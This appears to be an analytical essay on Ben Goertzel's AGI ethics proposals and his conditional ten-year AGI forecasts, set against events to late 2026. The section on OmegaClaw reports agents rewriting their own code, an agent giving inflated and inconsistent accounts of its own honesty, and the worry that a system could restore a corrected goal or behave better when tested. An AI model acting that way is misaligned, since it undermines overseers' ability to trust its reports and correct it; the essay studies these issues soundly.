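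Nobody understands what makes a mind capable of compassion as well as engineers understand what makes a bridge stand up. One of the 2010 critics gave the example of tigers, which may maul a keeper who has cared for them for years. Goertzel's account of moral development, written with Stephan Bugaj, has the same gap. It describes an AGI that progresses from erratic empathy through social convention and reasoned principle to compassion for all sentient beings, but doesn't explain where the initial empathy comes from. Parents also have many years in which they are stronger than the child and can correct their mistakes. The teachers of an AGI that outgrew them within a year would have much less time.

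### Whether good goals would last

Goertzel has done more mathematical work on keeping good goals than on creating them. The 2024 paper proposes metagoals, which are goals about how a system manages its other goals. The simplest kind relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let x and y be two states the system could be in, d the distance between them, and F the change that one round of self-modification makes. Suppose that, for some number c below 1, every pair of states satisfies

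d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

Repeated rounds then bring the system closer to a single state that F leaves unchanged. If c is 0.5, a system that starts 8 units from that state is at most 4 units away after one round, 2 after the second and 1 after the third. The metagoal is meant to make the system choose modifications that behave this way. In the paper, the states are probability distributions, and Goertzel only sketches the proofs.

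The theorem guarantees that the system settles into a stable state, but that state could be a cruel one. Goertzel told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate. He had also tried to show that a hostile AGI would become kind, but had not convinced himself. The designers therefore have to get the goals right at the start.

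His results also work best for systems with vast resources. A superintelligence might simulate the effects of a change to its code before making it, but a system at about the human level can't model itself and the world nearly as well. Goertzel acknowledged that he had no proof that these early systems would be stable. His mathematics is therefore weakest for the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, which he thinks is the most dangerous.

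*Goals That Grow Back* proposes a way to measure how stable a system's goals are. Most current systems lose a goal if someone deletes the sentence that states it. A person's honesty would probably regrow from memories, habits and relationships. Goertzel's test is to copy an agent into a sandbox, damage whatever supports one of its goals, and measure how long the goal takes to recover.

He also wants to use such measurements to decide how much change a system can take. Suppose each modification pushes it 3 units away from its goal, and the repair that follows halves its distance from the goal. A system that starts at its goal then never gets more than 6 units away, however often it changes. If each repair removes only 2 units, the distance grows by 1 unit every round without limit.

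The experiments had not yet been run when he wrote the post, and a reader raised a problem that they may not resolve. The measure records how far the system has moved from its goal, but not whether the move was justified, so a system could treat a valid correction as damage and restore the old goal. If developers gave an AGI a subtly wrong value and later corrected it, they would not want the AGI to restore it.

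### Building early systems and studying them

With no theory for early systems, much depends on the plan Goertzel set out in 2010. Researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. They would then develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a Nanny could be much more intelligent than humans without having to radically rewrite itself. Muehlhauser thought its builders would probably still have to work out how to keep its goals stable.

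Goertzel's team has begun to get evidence from its own agents. OmegaClaw, the team's LLM agent, sometimes completely misreads what a user wants and does the wrong thing. Agents have also occasionally disabled themselves by rewriting their own code, so the team now has the agent try changes on a clone first. This is how the plan should work, with a harmless failure leading to a safer design.

Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026) describes a less reassuring episode. An OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick recorded seven beliefs about itself as honestly as it could, but five were inflated, and its own audit caught none of the five. The agent later used this to criticise a paper on honesty that Goertzel had written with several LLMs, pointing out that a penalty for dishonesty has no effect on errors the system can't detect. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper to include audits that run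 on a schedule, whether or not the agent has noticed a contradiction.

Goertzel was impressed, and the criticism is sound. But the agent's account of the episode is inconsistent. In two messages it said a colleague's challenge had exposed five of its inflated beliefs, and in a later message it said only two. When Goertzel asked some days later whether it could carry out such audits, it replied that it had written much of the code but was not yet running it continuously. An agent's reports about its own honesty are evidently weak evidence, so researchers have to look at what it does.

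OmegaClaw's misreadings lead it to do something other than what its user wanted, which is close to what the critics of 2010 feared, although the misreadings are not hostile. They also give Goertzel's plan some support, because researchers can observe such failures long before superintelligence and try ways to reduce them.

These lessons may not carry over to stronger systems, though. Goertzel told Shapira that the agents were not smart enough to be dangerous, except by helping people do foolish things, and his team had not yet given them the goal system meant to make them compassionate. A more capable agent might also recognise a test and behave better in it than in ordinary use. A few failures in one team's agents are also far from enough for the theory of AGI ethics that Goertzel hoped for.

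The last step of the plan, in which humanity decides together what to do next, looks the least likely. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that a rational, democratic world government managing AGI for the common good was a pleasant idea, but that he couldn't see it happening in the next few years. He would rather spread control among many groups through open-source software and decentralised networks. Shapira doubted that so many owners of superhuman AI would keep each other in balance. Goertzel expected their systems to join in a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, because he thought cooperation solves more problems than conflict. He conceded that a mindplex could also be malevolent.

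Earlier in the debate, Shapira had asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would halve the time to everyone's next AI breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it up because he thought his own group would reach AGI first. Turning it up would also halve the time anyone had to study the early systems.

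## The ten-year timeline against events

Goertzel promised ten years on several occasions, so the deadlines differ. He also gave dates in a 2006 talk to Terasem, a transhumanist organisation, and a year before the book came out he offered to do the job in eight years. In *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (Goertzel, 2013), he asked the foundation of the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein for US$80 million to put 80 scientists and engineers to work on human-level AGI.

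| Occasion | Goertzel's estimate | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| TransVision talk, 2006 | Ten years | 2016, or 2017 as the title essay counts it |
| Terasem talk, 2006 | Powerful AGI by 2020, with a concerted funding effort | 2020 |
| Terasem talk, 2006 | Five years with Novamente, if the money came and everything went right | About 2011 |
| Singularity Summit, 2009 | Seven years left | 2016 |
| Title essay, 2010 | Ten years | 2020 |
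| Funding proposal, December 2013 | Eight years | End of 2021, if work had begun at once |
| Book, December 2014 | Ten years | End of 2024 |

All these dates passed without AGI, by Goertzel's own account. Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, wrote that machines were fast approaching human-level thinking but "we're not there yet". The missed dates don't disprove his forecast, because he only said what would happen if people tried. If people didn't try, a sceptic and a believer would both have expected no AGI by 2024.

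The book attracted little notice. Reviews and citations are hard to find, and most surviving reactions are to the talks. In 2009, The New Atlantis responded to the "if we really tried" caveat with "Darn" and hoped that nobody would write the Singularity in C++. In the 2026 debate, Shapira remembered the 2007 talk as a simple forecast of AGI in ten years, until Goertzel mentioned the condition.

Goertzel recalled the title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", but the titles on record from 2006 and 2007 refer to a positive Singularity. He gave several such talks and may have used both versions. The version he remembered sets a much easier goal, because it doesn't require a Singularity or a good outcome from one.

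### What specialists expected money to do

Goertzel had already helped collect some evidence on the condition in March 2009, when he and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in the series he founded. *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, gives the median dates by which respondents expected AI to pass a Turing test as 2020 with 10 percent probability, 2040 with 50 percent and 2075 with 90 percent. The title essay's ten years also ended in 2020, so these specialists gave AI about a 10 percent chance, with ordinary funding, of passing even the Turing test on that schedule.

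The survey respondents then considered a scenario with $100 billion for AGI research, which is very close to the book's own conditional claim. They changed their dates by only a few years, and the typical respondent's even-odds date would have stayed in the 2030s.

Goertzel and colleagues reported why respondents doubted that more funding would speed up AGI. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. One argued that researchers build new tools out of older ones, and that a crash programme can't skip the time this takes. Several expected a large influx of money to slow research down, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Respondents also pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was well funded but relied on a single approach and failed. Goertzel and colleagues noted that these people would have benefited most from more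 funding, so their doubts were probably sincere.

The survey had only 21 respondents, six of them PhD students, so a few different respondents could have shifted the median by years. AI Impacts adds that people who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI sooner than most people do. If so, the survey is stronger evidence against Goertzel's timeline, since even this optimistic group didn't expect AGI in ten years.

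A typo also led some respondents to read $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so they had good reason to expect a smaller effect. But this doesn't help the book's case, because the cost of Goertzel's hundred teams, about $2 billion, is closer to the mistaken figure than to the intended one.

The survey doesn't show whether the respondents understood what money would buy. A strong majority favoured designs that integrate several methods, as Goertzel did, and they were mostly judging what extra funding would do for research like their own. Later progress came from training one kind of network on far more data and computing power, which costs a great deal, so in that respect they underrated money. But the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, had to be invented first. A small team at Google devised it in 2017, and billions in funding followed. If a funder in 2010 had taken the advice of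 the specialists at AGI-09, most of the money would have gone to integrative designs such as OpenCog.

### Whether the world tried

When Shapira suggested that people had not tried hard enough, Goertzel replied, "The species certainly didn't." He said it is trying hard now, with trillion-dollar companies working on AGI and governments making policy for it. In his view, the people who control the money weren't willing to try until ChatGPT showed them what was possible.

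In the title essay, Goertzel complains that society spends little on AGI compared with chocolate. That comparison has since reversed. In a September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that the term AGI has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". Worldwide chocolate sales exceed $100 billion a year. Musser's figure is loose, since it covers no stated period and much of the money pays for data centres and commercial products. But if only 1 percent of one trillion dollars went to AGI research, that would be $10 billion, five times the cost of the hundred teams.

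Goertzel could still object that this isn't the effort he asked for. Most of the money has gone to one approach, and he told Shapira that nobody is trying to fix LLMs' lack of creativity because companies can make money without doing so. But he also told Shapira that "our species is really trying", so he can't easily make that objection.

Shapira gave Goertzel "a point" for this, agreeing that the share of the world's talent and money going into AI had risen sharply and that an earlier effort could have "shaved a few years off the timeline". The AGI-09 respondents said about the same. A few years is much less than the book's argument requires. Goertzel's first deadline was 2016 and he now expects AGI around 2029, so effort alone would have had to save thirteen years.

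Goertzel's own account of recent progress makes such a large saving hard to believe. He told Shapira that AI has approached human ability at about the same time as computers have approached the brain's processing power, and that researchers probably need many machines even to run the experiments that would improve their learning algorithms. If so, researchers in 2006 would have lacked the computers that the ten-year timeline assumes, however many people a funder had hired. Goertzel does think, though, that a real effort in 1995 would have produced much better chips. He may be right, but speeding up the whole chip industry is a far bigger undertaking than paying a hundred small teams.

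### Counting from late 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If the world began to try then, the ten years run to the end of 2032.

There is a fair case for counting this way. The title always made the ten years conditional on effort, and the rise in spending is public, so Goertzel isn't the only judge of when that effort began. The new start also moves the deadline to the end of 2032. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, after ten years of effort on this scale, he was wrong about what effort could do.

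But this count starts too late. Investors rushed in because ChatGPT worked, and it worked because researchers had already spent years on it. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 with an interest in human-level AI and $1 billion in pledges. That one organisation's pledges equalled half the cost of the hundred teams. Its first ten years ended in December 2025, a month before Goertzel wrote that we weren't there yet.

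The claim becomes untestable if the start of the ten years can move again. The phrase "really really try" doesn't specify how much effort is enough, so any failure could be taken as proof that people hadn't really tried. In 2032, Goertzel could say that the companies had backed the wrong design, or that the United States had never set up a Manhattan Project for AGI, which he told Shapira the country still lacked.

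Goertzel had avoided most of this trouble in his 2013 proposal, which started the clock when funding arrived and called for 80 people for eight years, at about $125,000 per person per year. After five years, the machine was supposed to have the general intelligence of a three- to five-year-old child. After eight, it was supposed to attend and pass college classes, improve its own algorithms and work as a research scientist. A funder could have stopped paying if the machine missed the five-year goal. The title essay could have done something similar by starting the clock in the first year that AGI research received $200 million, the yearly cost of the hundred teams.

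It would also have needed a definition of success. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, finds that a newer forecast, "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*, lacks one. Nathan Benaich, the investor who produces the report, grades his predictions every year, and a prediction with several conditions counts as correct only if all of them are met. By that rule, the prediction in the book's title would be correct only if AGI, a Singularity and a good outcome all came before the deadline.

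The 2032 deadline leaves less time to reach human-level AGI than it seems to. Goertzel allows six to twelve months for the first jump beyond human-level AGI, and he told Shapira that it would take another one or two years to become "way superhuman". If human-level AGI came in 2029, the second stage would fall between 2030 and 2032, just in time. If it came in 2032, which he also considers possible, the Singularity would probably come too late.

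### Where AI stood in late 2026

Some people think the first part has already happened. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's president considered the model AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed.

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Researchers have proposed many tests, from Turing's imitation game to holding down a job, but have never agreed on one, and several had not yet been tried on Astra. The society also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems as if they belonged to one. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes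 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model found the solution, and Astra formalised and verified it.

Astra's most striking scores were on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better in November. ARC Prize, which runs the test, recorded scores of 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

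In its account of the earlier model, the AGI Society explains that the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, while the standard setup treats every company's models alike. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted score is a reasonable measure of what the whole system can do. But a gap of nearly 30 points means the system depends heavily on software to preserve its reasoning. ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system is AGI.

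The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3 percent of projects. About a year earlier, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met it on 2.5 percent. An AI that falls short on more than half of such projects can't yet do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. But few freelancers could do 41 percent of them alone, because the projects come from many professions.

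Experts disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they use different criteria. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks it arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. He and Peter Norvig made this case in 2023. If they are right, AGI arrived before the book's 2024 deadline, although Goertzel deserves little credit, since he was dismissive of ChatGPT at the time. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn more than people do from much less reading.

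Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. This is a weak objection, because human-level AGI only has to match people. His stronger objection is that Astra lacks a creative spark.

### Newer forecasts

Goertzel's best guess for when AGI will arrive has moved by only about a year since 2023, whereas his deadline moved back eight years between 2006 and 2014. The Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute lists a 2023 talk of his as "AGI is 5 Years Away!", which gives 2028. According to Futurism's *Matter of Time*, he later thought three to eight years quite plausible. In January 2026 his best guess was 2027 or 2028, and he considered AGI in 2026 possible but not probable. In the debate with Shapira his best guess was 2029, and he allowed for anything from 2027 to 2032.

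These later forecasts also no longer depend on an effort that might not happen, so events can prove them wrong. One, from the January article, has already come true. He expected AI to contribute to long-standing open problems in mathematics, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Unlike the book, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given a year and a probability for AGI without making the forecast conditional on funding. Futurism notes that for more than a decade he had given even odds of AGI by 2028. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that his estimate had risen. "Minimal AGI" may be an easier target than the human-level AGI Goertzel has in mind.

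Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, is more sceptical. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called Astra impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks for AI, and as far as he knew in September 2026, no system had managed any of them. He also expected the new models to do best where their answers can be verified, and November's mathematical proofs fit that well.

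The latest date is 2050, which Lee reports was the median forecast in spring 2026 from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. This demanding definition accounts for some of the gap between 2050 and Goertzel's 2029.

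The panel may also be too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. AI experts had underestimated that progress, and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had underestimated it even more. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short period for judging a forecast that runs to 2050, and the last of LEAP's tasks could take much longer than the first.
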